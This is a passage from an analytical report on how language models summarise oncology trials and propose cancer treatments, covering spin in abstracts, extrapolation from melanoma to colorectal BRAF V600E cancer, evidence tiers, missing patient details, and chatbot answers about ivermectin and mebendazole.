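Other tests have gone much better. Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, had ten models summarise abstracts about prostate cancer. A panel of five models broke the summaries into separate statements and checked each one against the original title and abstract. On average, 88.9% of the statements passed, even though the models tested were already old by 2026. Lay summaries written by people scored only 61.6%, but they covered different papers, and their writers often added background, which counted against them if it wasn't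 in the abstract. Some of the researchers work for the drug company Pfizer.

Doctors in Toronto have had good results with a newsletter called *Trial Files*, which uses a model to summarise new trials in general medicine. In *Trial Files*, Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) checked 30 summaries from September and October 2025 against the abstracts. The model got the comparison treatment wrong in two summaries, the number of patients in one and the main outcome in one. It made no mistakes about who the patients were or what treatment they received.

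In an earlier test with 96 abstracts, the wording of the prompt made a large difference. The prompt "Summarize this abstract" produced the correct number of patients in 44.8% of summaries. A detailed prompt, which listed what to include and told the model to leave out anything the abstract didn't report, raised this to 85.4%. The share of summaries that correctly reported the comparison groups rose from 75.8% to 94.7%. Missing details counted as errors, so part of the gain came from the model including details it had previously left out. A list of required details seems more useful than the general request for accuracy that backfired for Peters and Chin-Yee, although the two tests measured different things.

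The newsletter excludes cancer trials, and its checks cover individual facts, not the overall conclusion. A summary of the invented trial could state the correct patients, drug, comparison and main outcome, pass every check, and still conclude that drug X improves survival.

### When the paper itself oversells the treatment

All of these tests score a summary against its source, so one that repeats an exaggerated abstract word for word gets a perfect score. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used a model to rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion, where researchers usually explain their doubts. A model that can't get past a paywall has only the abstract, with its often stronger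 claims, to summarize.

Spin is wording in a paper that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. In cancer research it often involves a surrogate endpoint. *Evaluation of spin in oncology clinical trials* (2019) examined abstracts of trials that measured both overall survival and a surrogate. Spin in the conclusions most often came from relying on a significant result for the surrogate. The researchers in the invented trial could do this by concluding their abstract with "drug X significantly improved progression-free survival" and mentioning overall survival only in the results section.

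A few words can also spin a result. One trial compared two treatments in 400 women with advanced breast cancer. The hazard ratio for the cancer growing was 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.14), so the new treatment could have slowed the cancer's growth by a useful amount or sped it up a little. The published abstract called the new treatment "at least as effective" as the older one and described the results as slightly in its favour. Researchers who later rewrote the abstract without spin concluded that the new treatment "was not more effective".

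*Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014) is a randomised trial by Isabelle Boutron and colleagues of how spin affects doctors. The researchers took 30 abstracts of cancer trials that had failed to show a significant benefit on their main outcome, and rewrote each one without spin. They hid the names of the treatments and randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read either an original abstract or a rewritten one. Clinicians who read an original rated the treatment's benefit 0.71 points higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 10. They also rated the trial as less rigorous and were keener to read the full article, which may mean that some of them were suspicious.

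In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 22 models the same abstracts and questions. Spin raised the models' ratings of benefit by 3.38 points on average, nearly five times its effect on clinicians, and every model was more affected than the clinicians. The models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced.

Part of that gap may be reasonable, because the rewritten abstracts sometimes contain results that the originals leave out. One original, about a test for abnormal cells in the cervix, reports a favourable result for women with mild abnormalities but omits the result for all the women, which shows no significant difference. The rewritten version includes the overall result, so a model should rate the test lower after reading it. But the clinicians read the same pairs, and their ratings changed much less.

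The effect also seems to carry over into summaries for patients. Yun and colleagues had the models rewrite the abstracts in language suitable for a child of about ten, then had three models rate how beneficial the treatments seemed. The ratings were between 2.47 and 4.32 points higher when the summary came from an abstract with spin. Spin also influences the models that gave the ratings, so these figures can't show how a patient would react, or whether the summaries exaggerated more than the abstracts did.

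Spin also appears to influence patients when it is in material written for them. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news stories*, Boutron and colleagues (2019) asked patients and carers to rate drugs after reading news stories. For drugs in phase 3 or later trials, the average rating of benefit was 7.2 with spin and 4.9 without it. This gap was larger than the one among clinicians who read abstracts, although a news story is a different kind of text. If an AI summary preserves the spin in an abstract, it is probably more likely to mislead a patient's daughter than an oncologist.

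### Using models to detect spin

Many models can recognise spin when asked to look for it. In tests by Yun and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly classified 97% of the abstracts as containing spin or not. The average across all models was 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. But models that were good at spotting spin still gave inflated ratings when the prompt didn't mention it.

Asking a model to check for spin before rating the treatment reduced the average effect from 3.38 points to 1.14, close to the figure for clinicians. For example, GPT-4o mini had rated the cervical test 7 with spin and 3 without, but after checking for spin it gave ratings of 4 and 2. This worked better than telling the models whether an abstract contained spin, which left an effect of 1.94 points. It helped less with a second set of 150 abstracts from other fields, for which a model had written the versions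 without spin. Patients and doctors can still try it easily by adding one sentence to the prompt.

A model can also judge a trial's result more accurately when it reads more than the conclusion. Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, collected 250 randomised cancer trials, of which 104 had failed to meet their primary endpoint, the main outcome chosen in advance. They asked three OpenAI models whether each trial had succeeded. The best model, o1, was right 92% of the time when given only the abstract's conclusion and 97% of the time when given the title and the whole abstract.

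o1 classified ten of the failed trials as successful from the conclusion alone, but not from the full abstract. Six of these conclusions didn't mention the primary endpoint. Another mentioned an improvement in one subgroup, and another mixed the primary endpoint with secondary ones without saying which was which. The other two correctly named the better treatment, so they weren't really spin, but they didn't indicate that it was the older one, and o1 treated it as the new one. A retrieval system could easily cause the same mistake by passing on a conclusion without the methods and results.

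The researchers suggest using such disagreements to alert editors and reviewers to unclear writing. They don't think the method is reliable enough to run without human review, and they tested it only on trials with two groups and one primary endpoint. Still, their results suggest that models can answer a narrow question about a trial very well. "Did this trial meet its primary endpoint?" is safer to ask than "Does this drug work?" But if the primary endpoint in the invented trial was progression-free survival, the answer to the first question would be yes, and the reader would also have to ask whether patients lived longer.

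*Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, October 2026) examined one part of the problem of spin, outcome switching, in which researchers plan to measure one thing but report another. For example, a trial might plan to measure both knee pain and movement but report only pain. The task was to decide whether a planned outcome and a reported outcome matched, using 2,496 pairs from trials across medicine.

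Three small, freely available models voted on each pair and were right 90% of the time. Nearly 80% of the pairs didn't match, so a program that always answered "no match" would have been right almost as often. On F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed matches against false ones, the models reached 0.78. Older language models trained specifically for this task had scored between 0.87 and 0.90, though on a version of the data that included duplicates. The largest model tested here was tiny by 2026 standards, so a leading model might do much better. The small models could also explain their decisions. Ajdovec and colleagues judged more than half of the explanations valuable, but about one in ten contained something made up.

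## How a trial result is misapplied to an individual patient

Suppose a model accurately summarises a hypothetical stomach cancer trial in which drug X delayed progression in fairly fit patients who had received one earlier treatment. The man asking about it is 76, and his cancer has grown despite three treatments. He spends most of the day in a chair, and his kidneys work at about half the normal rate. If the model proposes drug X, it is relying on a trial that he would not have been allowed to join.

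Extrapolation means applying a trial result to patients who differ from those studied. Oncologists do this routinely, often for good reasons, but they usually know when they are doing it. If an AI summary says only that "drug X delayed progression in advanced stomach cancer", the patient's family can't tell whether the patient resembles the people in the trial or whether the proposed treatment is an extrapolation.

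### Comparing the patient with the trial

*Improved Survival with Vemurafenib in Melanoma with BRAF V600E Mutation* (Chapman, Hauschild and colleagues, 2011) describes a phase 3 trial with fairly typical entry criteria, the rules for who can join. Participants were adults who had melanoma that surgeons couldn't remove and had not had drug treatment for it. They needed the BRAF V600E mutation, confirmed by a central laboratory, a performance status of 0 or 1, a life expectancy of at least three months, and adequate blood counts, liver function and kidney function. People whose cancer had spread to the brain could join only if treatment had kept it stable there for more than three months. The researchers screened 2,107 people and enrolled 675.

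A drug that helps patients at one stage of a cancer may not help those at another. For example, irinotecan is a standard drug for colon cancer that has spread to other organs, but randomised trials failed to show a clear benefit from adding it to chemotherapy after surgery for stage III disease. A summary stating only that irinotecan works in colon cancer is therefore a poor reason to give it to a patient who has had surgery for stage III disease.

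Earlier treatments matter partly because a cancer that has survived several drugs is often harder to treat, and partly because some drugs are mainly for cancers that have become resistant to a particular earlier drug. In June 2024, Brown, Shah and colleagues (2025, *Precision Oncology in Non-small Cell Lung Cancer*) asked several versions of ChatGPT, all since replaced by newer models, about 12 genetic types of advanced lung cancer. One question described an untreated patient with a fusion of the gene ROS1. GPT-4 and GPT-4o both listed lorlatinib, which the guideline didn't include for untreated patients. Both answers linked the drug to cancers that had stopped responding to crizotinib, but still listed it for this patient, who had never taken crizotinib. GPT-4o named drugs outside the guideline in five of its 12 answers, while a version of GPT-4 given guideline documents and detailed instructions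 never did.

Organ function and performance status, a score of how well a patient manages daily activities, largely determine whether the patient can tolerate a treatment. Suppose a melanoma trial enrolled only people with a status of 0 (fully active) or 1 (limited only in strenuous activity), and the new drug improved survival in both groups. A summary stating that patients benefited "regardless of performance status" would be accurate about the trial but misleading for a man who spends most of the day in a chair, because nobody that frail took part. If his kidneys clear a drug slowly, a normal dose can also build up to a toxic level.

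A patient's other medicines can also make a well-matched drug dangerous. Vemurafenib, the drug in the melanoma trial, can lengthen the QT interval, part of the heartbeat on an electrocardiogram, which raises the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm. *Phase II Pilot Study of Vemurafenib* (Kopetz, Desai and colleagues, 2015) excluded people whose average interval was already 500 milliseconds or more, and measured an average increase of 12.5 milliseconds in those who took the drug. Some common antibiotics and antidepressants also lengthen the interval, and a patient may not think to mention them when asking about cancer.

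Failing one eligibility criterion doesn't always rule a drug out. Chapman and colleagues excluded people who had had most other kinds of cancer in the past five years, probably to make the survival results easier to interpret. A woman with melanoma who had early breast cancer four years ago would fail that criterion, but that history gives little reason to expect that vemurafenib won't work on her melanoma. To decide which differences matter, a reader has to know why the researchers chose each criterion, and trial reports often don't explain this.

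### One mutation in two cancers

BRAF is a gene for a protein that passes growth signals inside cells. The V600E mutation replaces valine with glutamate at position 600 of the protein, leaving the protein permanently switched on. About half of skin melanomas carry a BRAF mutation, usually V600E, as do 5% to 8% of colorectal cancers that have spread. Vemurafenib blocks the mutated protein.

In a melanoma trial by Chapman and colleagues, tumours shrank enough to count as a response in 106 of the 219 patients on vemurafenib who could be assessed (48%), compared with 12 of 220 (5%) on dacarbazine, a chemotherapy drug. The death rate on vemurafenib was 37% of the rate on dacarbazine (hazard ratio 0.37).

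Kopetz and colleagues gave the same dose to 21 people with metastatic colorectal cancer and the same mutation. One responded (5%, 95% confidence interval 1% to 24%). Median progression-free survival was 2.1 months, and seven patients had severe side effects that the researchers attributed to the drug.

The colorectal patients had received far more treatment than the melanoma patients, which could have made their cancers harder to shrink. But vemurafenib had also produced a 53% response rate in an earlier trial in previously treated melanoma patients, so earlier treatment can't explain most of the gap. Blood levels of the drug were also similar in the two cancers, so the difference seems to lie in the tumours.

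*Unresponsiveness of colon cancer to BRAF(V600E) inhibition through feedback activation of EGFR* (2012) offers an explanation for why vemurafenib works less well in colon cancer than in melanoma. EGFR is a protein on the cell surface that sends growth signals inwards, and BRAF helps carry them. When vemurafenib blocks BRAF in a colon cancer cell, EGFR quickly becomes more active and the cell keeps growing. According to *Targeting BRAF and RAS in Colorectal Cancer*, EGFR activates CRAF, a protein related to BRAF, which restarts the same chain of signals further down. In laboratory cells this took about a day. Melanoma cells have little EGFR, so they mostly can't restart the signals this way. In the 2012 study, adding EGFR to melanoma cells made them resistant to vemurafenib. Blocking both EGFR and BRAF worked much better against colon cancers than vemurafenib alone, in laboratory dishes and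 in mice.

A model that found only the melanoma papers could produce the following argument. The patient's colon cancer has a BRAF V600E mutation. Vemurafenib blocks the protein that this mutation produces. In a phase 3 trial of patients with the mutation, 48% of those given vemurafenib responded, and the vemurafenib group lived longer than the chemotherapy group. Vemurafenib is therefore a promising option. Every statement before the conclusion is true, so checking the references would not reveal the mistake. The argument assumes, without stating it, that a drug's effect depends on the mutation and not on where the cancer began.

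Scientists found the same idea plausible. Experiments on colorectal cancer cells had suggested that vemurafenib would stop their growth, which is partly why Kopetz and colleagues ran the trial. A leading model today would probably avoid this error because so much has since been written about it. The risk is greater with a mutation that few people have studied, because there may be no trial that would expose the mistake.

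Case reports can make the wrong inference look better supported. *BRAF Inhibitors for BRAF V600E Mutant Colorectal Cancers* describes a 59-year-old man whose colon cancer had spread to his lungs. He had a remarkable response to vemurafenib, became resistant after about six months and died 20 months after diagnosis. The report compares this with an expected survival of 4.7 months, whereas Kopetz and colleagues give a median of about 12 months for such patients. Although the patient died, the report concludes that BRAF inhibitors, alone or in combination, "provide a chance for curing" people with this cancer. One good response is also roughly what we would expect from the trial results if a few dozen such patients took the drug.

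Doctors now have an effective way to target the mutation in colorectal cancer. On 24 February, the FDA (2026) granted full approval to encorafenib, a newer BRAF inhibitor, combined with cetuximab, which blocks EGFR, and fluorouracil-based chemotherapy. In a phase 3 trial in people with no previous treatment for metastatic disease, 61% responded to one version of this combination, compared with 40% on standard treatment. Median survival was 30.3 months, compared with 15.1 months on standard treatment. The 61% isn't directly comparable with the 5% for vemurafenib, because these patients were previously untreated and chemotherapy accounts for much of the response. The FDA had earlier approved encorafenib and cetuximab without chemotherapy for people whose cancer had grown after treatment, as AACR's *First-line Combination Therapy for BRAF-mutated Metastatic Colorectal Cancer* explains. So a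 model that picks the right drugs must also pick the version that fits the patient's treatment history.

### Evidence tiers

Molecular tumour boards use scales to grade the evidence for matching a drug to a genetic alteration. Two common scales are OncoKB's levels and ESMO's ESCAT. They don't match exactly, but their main steps are similar.

| Best evidence for the match | OncoKB | ESCAT |
|---|---|---|
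| Established benefit in this cancer | Level 1 or 2 | Tier I |
| Promising results in patients with this cancer | Level 3A | Tier II |
| Benefit shown in patients with another cancer | Level 3B | Tier III |
| Laboratory or other biological evidence | Level 4 | Tier IV |

OncoKB also has separate levels for alterations that predict resistance to a drug. ESCAT has one tier for alterations whose matched drugs shrink tumours without clearly helping patients, and another for alterations with no evidence that they can guide treatment.

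Before anyone had tested vemurafenib in colorectal cancer, the match would have belonged in the third row, because the benefit had been shown in melanoma. A proposal that describes the drug only as "targeting BRAF V600E" leaves out which cancer the evidence came from. The reader then can't tell whether a phase 3 trial supports the treatment in the patient's type of cancer, or whether it has worked only in another type or only in mice.

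Stating an evidence tier can still mislead if the tier applies to a different combination of drug, alteration and cancer. BRAF V600E is a level 1 biomarker in colorectal cancer because of encorafenib and cetuximab. A model could report this correctly and then propose vemurafenib alone, which that tier does not cover. The Tübingen search system used OncoKB to choose genes, so the evidence there may not have supported the drug the model then named.

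A high tier also does not mean that the drug suits the patient. The encorafenib combination would still be rated level 1 for someone with severe liver disease, even though liver damage is one of the drug's listed risks.

### Variants of uncertain significance

Genetic reports on tumours often list many alterations, including some whose effects nobody has established. These are called variants of uncertain significance, and they may drive the cancer or do nothing.

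The BRAF protein has 766 positions, and a change at any of them could appear in a report under the same gene name. V600E is well understood, and there is some evidence on V600K, a different change at the same position. Ten patients in the melanoma trial's vemurafenib group turned out to have V600K, and four of them responded. For a rare change elsewhere in the protein, there may be no data from treated patients. A model that searches for "BRAF" and the cancer type will still find the V600E trials and can easily apply their results to a variant that none of the participants had.

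This mistake could harm the patient as well as waste time. According to its prescribing information, encorafenib can promote the growth of tumours whose BRAF gene is normal. A tumour with an uncertain BRAF variant may respond the same way if the variant turns out to be harmless.

Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *OpenMTB-Audit*, list errors that a safety check should catch. These include presenting an uncertain variant as a drug target and "wrong context" cases, in which the evidence for a drug comes from a different cancer. An uncertain variant may still be useful, because laboratories reclassify variants as evidence accumulates, and a molecular tumour board may look for experiments on the altered protein or for a trial that accepts patients with such variants. But a treatment proposal should use the laboratory's current classification, which a family leaves out if they type in only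 the gene's name.

### What the model doesn't know

For lung cancer, Ashrafi and colleagues consider four facts critical to judging a proposed drug: the stage, the performance status, the earlier treatments and whether a valid test has confirmed the biomarker. If one is missing, the safest response is often to ask for it. The patient with the ROS1 fusion was described in a single line that didn't mention performance status or brain scans, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o each named three drugs without asking about either. The question invited a direct answer, as most questions from patients do.

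Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, tested whether models request the information they need. They gave 32 models 20 difficult blood cancer cases in three rounds. In each round, a model could request test results one at a time before it gave a diagnosis and a treatment plan. Models obtained about 57% of the available information in the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, when the genetic results that often determine treatment became available. In that round they made fewer than two requests on average. One case was a relapsed leukaemia with a mutation in FLT3, a gene that existing drugs can target. Of the 19 models that began with a correct diagnosis in this case, 18 ended with a wrong or incomplete one.

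Some of that decline came from the scoring, because the last round required a more specific diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score, at 68%. Models that obtained more of the information also tended to score higher, though this may be because better models do both. The written reasoning did little to reveal the problem, since 91% of the explanations that the researchers graded passed a threshold for good clinical reasoning. A patient's daughter who reads a careful argument cannot easily tell that the model never requested the genetic test.

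Even when a model has the patient's full record, the wording of the request affects the quality of its treatment decisions. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models on the records of 405 people with cancer of the nasopharynx, the area behind the nose. With a focused question, the best model scored about 94 out of 100 for its treatment decisions, but no model scored above 56 for staging. When the request was broad and open-ended, as "What should we try next?" would be, all 30 models made worse decisions about the same records. Adding a detailed checklist to the prompt improved decisions, but the answers also contained more unsupported claims and broke more safety requirements.

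*Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (Turk, 2026) tested whether models change their advice when the facts change. Turk used software to alter one fact at a time in the records of 224 tumour board cases, such as changing "HER2-positive" to "HER2-negative". Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, made recommendations from both versions of each record. Another model scored each pair of recommendations as 1 if the advice changed as it should, 0.5 if it partly changed and 0 if it did not change.

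| Change to the record | Range of the six models' average scores |
|---|---|
| An earlier treatment failed | 0.58 to 0.87 |
| A biomarker result changed | 0.33 to 0.52 |
| Biomarker results deleted | 0.23 to 0.41 |
| Surgery added or removed | 0.04 to 0.17 |

The models usually changed their answers when a treatment had already failed, which is encouraging for patients on their second or third drug. The surgery scores were very low but are hard to trust, because medical professionals who reviewed a sample found that 29 of its 49 surgery cases made no medical sense. For example, the software had added an operation meant to cure the patient to the record of someone whose cancer had already spread. A model that sensibly ignored the operation scored 0. Some edits also changed one passage of a record and left others that contradicted it.

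The biomarker scores are more worrying, though they too may be unfairly low. Turk wrote the scoring rules without review by an oncologist. One rule requires models to drop trastuzumab deruxtecan when HER2 becomes negative, but doctors use that drug for some breast cancers that are officially HER2-negative yet have a little of the protein. Even so, flawed edits and rules seem unlikely to explain all of the failures. Turk gives the example of a model that proposes the same chemotherapy for every pancreatic cancer. It will often agree with the experts, so nobody will notice that it isn't using the patient's details until one of them should change the treatment.

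Missing facts also affect other parts of a proposal. In *MedClarify* (2026), a test in general medicine, hiding laboratory results from models reduced their diagnostic accuracy by 19.8 percentage points. Seah, Bitterman and colleagues found in *Can Language Models Identify Side Effects of Breast Cancer Radiation Treatments?* (2026) that naming the part of the body a patient had irradiated substantially changed the side effects models listed. Some change is right because the risks depend on the site, but a patient who types only "radiation" won't know which site, if any, the answer is based on.

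### When no trial fits

Refusing to extrapolate from trial results would leave many patients without useful advice. Rare cancers together make up almost a quarter of all cancers, according to *BRAF-targeted therapy in non-melanomatous BRAF-mutant tumours* (Lefkovits, McLean and colleagues, 2026). The review covers 36 studies of BRAF drugs outside melanoma, with 3,141 patients. Half had colorectal cancer, but only five had pancreatic cancer and one had anal cancer. A phase 3 trial of a BRAF drug in anal cancer is unlikely, so an oncologist treating a patient with BRAF-mutant anal cancer has to reason from results in other tumours. Oncologists also have to extrapolate in common cancers when the patient is older or more ill than the people in the trials.

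Extrapolating from melanoma to other cancers has also worked. In *Efficacy of Vemurafenib in Patients With Non–Small-Cell Lung Cancer*, 37% of 62 patients with BRAF V600 mutations responded to vemurafenib alone. The FDA later gave accelerated approval to dabrafenib combined with trametinib for advanced solid tumours with BRAF V600E, wherever they began, except colorectal cancer. The approval applies only if earlier treatment has failed and no satisfactory alternative remains. The melanoma results couldn't have shown researchers that the extrapolation would work for lung cancer but fail for colon cancer. To learn that, they needed an understanding of the biology and, above all, results from patients with those cancers.

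Applying a trial result to a different cancer is easier to defend when the patient has no better-supported option and there is more reason than a matching gene name to expect the drug to work. Whoever proposes the drug should have looked for reports of it failing as well as succeeding. The patient should be well enough to take it and should know that the evidence comes from people with other cancers. Someone also needs to decide in advance when to check whether the drug is working, and to stop it if it isn't.

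By these standards, giving vemurafenib to people with colorectal cancer was reasonable when Kopetz and colleagues did it. Laboratory results supported the idea, and 15 of the 21 patients had already had at least three treatments for metastatic disease. Testing in melanoma patients had helped establish a tolerable dose. The researchers scanned participants about every eight weeks and published the disappointing result so that others could learn from it. Proposing vemurafenib alone to a similar patient today would be hard to justify, because of that result and because a drug combination works better.

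## When a model proposes unapproved or unproven drugs

Patients have taken vemurafenib with different levels of approval and evidence behind it. In the months before the FDA first approved it in August 2011, several hundred Americans with melanoma got it through a special access programme. Kopetz and colleagues gave it to colorectal cancer patients in a trial. Some doctors have prescribed it off-label for lung cancer with a BRAF V600E mutation, a use the NCCN has listed as an option for people who can't tolerate a combination of drugs. Anyone who takes it alone for colorectal cancer today is using an unproven treatment. An AI report could describe all four situations as "a targeted option for BRAF V600E", and the reader wouldn't know which one applied.

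### Four kinds of proposal

| Proposal | Usual evidence | Who supervises | How a US patient gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-label use backed by trials or guidelines | Results in people with this cancer | The oncologist | Ordinary prescription |
| Trial drug | Laboratory results, sometimes earlier trials | The trial team, an ethics committee and the regulator | Joining the trial |
| Unapproved drug through expanded access | Some results in people, but too few for approval | The oncologist, with an ethics committee and the FDA | The company agrees to supply it and the FDA allows it |
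| Unproven treatment | Cells, mice, case reports or surveys | Sometimes nobody | Prescription, private clinic or online shop |

"Off-label" describes a drug's legal status, not the evidence for it. Vemurafenib is off-label for lung cancer, and ivermectin, a drug for parasitic worms, is off-label for every cancer. A model that calls ivermectin "FDA-approved and available off-label" is correct, but the approval is unrelated to cancer. Medicare generally covers an off-label cancer drug if NCCN guidelines or a similar reference recommend it.

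A trial drug may have less evidence behind it than an off-label one, since a phase 1 trial can be the first time anyone has taken it. The trial's protocol protects participants by setting the dose, the blood tests, the scans and the point at which treatment stops. A listing in a trial registry shows only that researchers want to test a drug.

Expanded access, also called compassionate use, lets a seriously ill patient take an unapproved drug if they have no satisfactory alternative and cannot join a clinical trial. The oncologist first asks the manufacturer, which can refuse. If it agrees, the oncologist applies to the FDA, an ethics committee or one of its members reviews the plan, and the patient gives consent. The oncologist must then report serious side effects and the outcome. The FDA allows about 99% of requests, but that figure excludes patients the manufacturer turned down. A model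 can quickly find a promising drug that the manufacturer may not agree to supply.

Since 2018, a federal "right to try" law has offered American patients another route to unapproved drugs. Someone with a life-threatening illness can take a drug without permission from the FDA or an ethics committee if it has completed a phase 1 trial and the company agrees to supply it.

Patients may take an unproven treatment without any supervision. Fenbendazole, a relative of mebendazole, is an animal dewormer that the FDA has not approved for people, and a patient can order it without speaking to anyone. A proposal for any unusual drug should therefore include how the patient would get it and who would watch for harm.

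### How often chatbots go along with a bad question

The best-known test of chatbots on unproven treatments is an audit by Tiller and colleagues, *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (*BMJ Open*, April 2026). In February 2025, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each subject rated the answers. They called an answer problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment or to harm.

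Of the 250 answers, which covered five subjects, 30% were somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, or 49.6% in all. The chatbots did much worse on nutrition and athletic performance than on cancer. About a quarter of the cancer answers were problematic, according to The Conversation's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026). Many news reports wrongly applied the 49.6% total to cancer treatment alone, including The Independent's *AI chatbots are offering cancer patients alternatives to chemo* (2026), Madhyamam's *Nearly half of AI chatbot responses on cancer treatment ‘problematic’* and one in Health Tech World.

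A quarter of 50 answers is only 12 or 13, so a different choice of ten cancer questions could easily have changed the result. Health Tech World mentions that the researchers also asked whether 5G and antiperspirants cause cancer, so the figure isn't a rate for treatment advice alone.

When asked which alternative therapies are better than chemotherapy, the chatbots warned that such therapies are unproven but then presented acupuncture, herbal medicine and "cancer-fighting diets" alongside chemotherapy as though they deserved similar consideration, according to Landymore in *AI Chatbots Telling Cancer Patients to Try Useless Woo-Woo Treatments*. Tiller worries that this "both-sides approach" could lead a patient to forgo treatment that works. The chatbots refused to answer only two of the 250 questions. Both refusals came from Meta AI, and one was about alternative cancer treatments.

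The researchers worded the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and BMJ Group reports that they acknowledge this may have overstated the problem. AI companies call such questions unrealistic. Tiller replies that people who already believe in a remedy ask about it this way. That seems right for some patients, but the audit still doesn't measure everyday use. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* describes a different test, which used ordinary questions about approved cancer drugs that patients take by mouth. Copilot and Gemini gave highly accurate answers but often left out relevant information.

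In the audit, 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers were responses to open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list. "What else could we try?" is a question of this kind, and a model asked for five options may give five even when only two are good.

The audit tested the free versions of chatbots from early 2025, and newer models have since replaced all of them. No one seems to have published a repeat with current models, or a test of what they tell cancer patients about ivermectin or mebendazole. A leading model that searches the web will probably give a warning, because a search now brings up many. Mayo Clinic, for example, tells patients that there is no evidence these drugs treat cancer in people and that doses suggested online can be dangerous. But the chatbots in the audit also gave warnings, and then listed the alternatives. It would be more useful to test how a model responds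 when someone replies that they have already decided to take ivermectin and asks what dose to take.

### The published case for ivermectin and mebendazole

Ivermectin and mebendazole are old, cheap drugs for parasites. Both have slowed cancer in the laboratory, and Black Dot Research's *Does a new study show that 84.4% of cancer patients taking Ivermectin* (2026) mentions a Johns Hopkins experiment in which mebendazole slowed pancreatic cancer in mice. These results are a reason to study the drugs. However, cancer drugs that enter clinical trials have generally looked promising in the laboratory too, and only 3.4% of them succeeded in a 2019 analysis cited by Science Feedback. Some of the laboratory work on ivermectin has also been retracted, including a paper on brain tumour cells that Gao, Liu and colleagues withdrew in April (*Retraction*, 2026).

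A few reports describe cancer patients who took mebendazole. In one, a 48-year-old man with metastatic cancer was stable for 19 months after starting the drug, but his cancer was growing again after 24 months. In another, three people with cancers of the urinary or reproductive organs improved on the drug, but Science Feedback points out that two of them were also having chemotherapy. Olunga, Jaoko and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research on ivermectin in *Molecular targets of ivermectin as a potential repurposed drug in cancer therapy* and called the clinical evidence preliminary.

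In April 2026, *Real-World Clinical Outcomes of Ivermectin and Mebendazole in Cancer Patients*, by Nicolas Hulscher and 11 co-authors, reported a "clinical benefit" in 84.4% of patients. The patients had received capsules containing both drugs through The Wellness Company, an American telehealth business that sells them. The paper discloses that all 12 authors have ties to the company. One of them, Harvey Risch, is an emeritus professor at Yale who chairs the US President's Cancer Panel, according to Bragman (2026), in *Chair of President's Cancer Panel Co-Authors Ivermectin Cancer Study*.

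The company's patients described their own cancer in an online survey at the start and again six months later. The investigators didn't examine anyone or review any scans. Of 197 patients, 122 answered the second survey. Of those, 48.4% reported that their cancer had shrunk or gone, and another 36% reported that it hadn't got worse. The investigators combined these groups to get 84.4%, or 103 people.

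The true share who benefited could be anywhere from 52% to 90%, depending on how the other 75 patients fared. It would be 52% (103 of 197) if they had all died or got worse, and 90% if they were all doing well.

Even a complete set of answers wouldn't have shown whether the capsules worked, because there was no control group of similar patients who didn't take them. Science-Based Medicine notes that most participants had received, or were still receiving, surgery, chemotherapy, radiation or other conventional treatment, and that most described their cancer as "not spreading" when they joined. Someone whose surgeon had removed the whole tumour could have counted as a success six months later, so the same people might have had about as good results with sugar pills.

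*Anticancer Research*, a peer-reviewed journal, accepted the paper 16 days after receiving it and published it on 27 May. In June the journal attached an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers while a journal investigates. The editors asked for records confirming the 197 diagnoses, medical proof that tumours had shrunk, and evidence that an ethics committee had approved the study or exempted it. An earlier version of the paper had stated that the study didn't need ethics review. Black Dot Research reports that the notice also criticised the lack of a control group, but the full text reproduced by Science-Based Medicine doesn't mention a control group. The editors were asking whether the data were real and ethically collected, and a study can meet both conditions without showing that a drug works.

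The journal's publisher appears to have withdrawn the paper. *What Happened to This Cancer Study?* (H G, 2026), a short post for a group called Rocky Mountain Atheists, reported on 11 November that a study of the two drugs in cancer patients had been retracted and removed, and the description fits this paper. People had downloaded the paper more than 85,000 times before the journal published it, according to *Ivermectin isn’t a cancer miracle drug, but influencers claim otherwise* (Kansas Press Association, 2026). A model that finds one of those early copies, or a post quoting it, may miss the retraction.

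Suppose a model condenses all this to "In a peer-reviewed study of 197 cancer patients, 84.4% benefited from ivermectin and mebendazole." The journal reviewed the paper, 197 patients enrolled, and 84.4% is the published figure. But the percentage applies to 122 people, and "benefited from" attributes whatever happened to them to the drugs. Someone who checked the citation would find the right number but would miss the problem unless they noticed that the study had no comparison group.

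A model could also write, truthfully, that the US National Cancer Institute is studying ivermectin, and a family could easily think there is a trial they might join. KFF Health News reports that the study is preclinical, so it involves no patients, and that some of the institute's scientists object to spending money on it.

### Demand after a podcast

Many patients will bring up these drugs without prompting from a model. On 9 January 2025, the actor Mel Gibson told the podcaster Joe Rogan that three friends with stage 4 cancer had recovered after taking ivermectin and fenbendazole. D'Andre's *Ivermectin-Benzimidazole Prescribing Following Celebrity Endorsement* describes a later study of the records of 68 million patients at 67 US healthcare organisations. Researchers counted prescriptions for ivermectin on the same day as a benzimidazole, the drug family that includes mebendazole.

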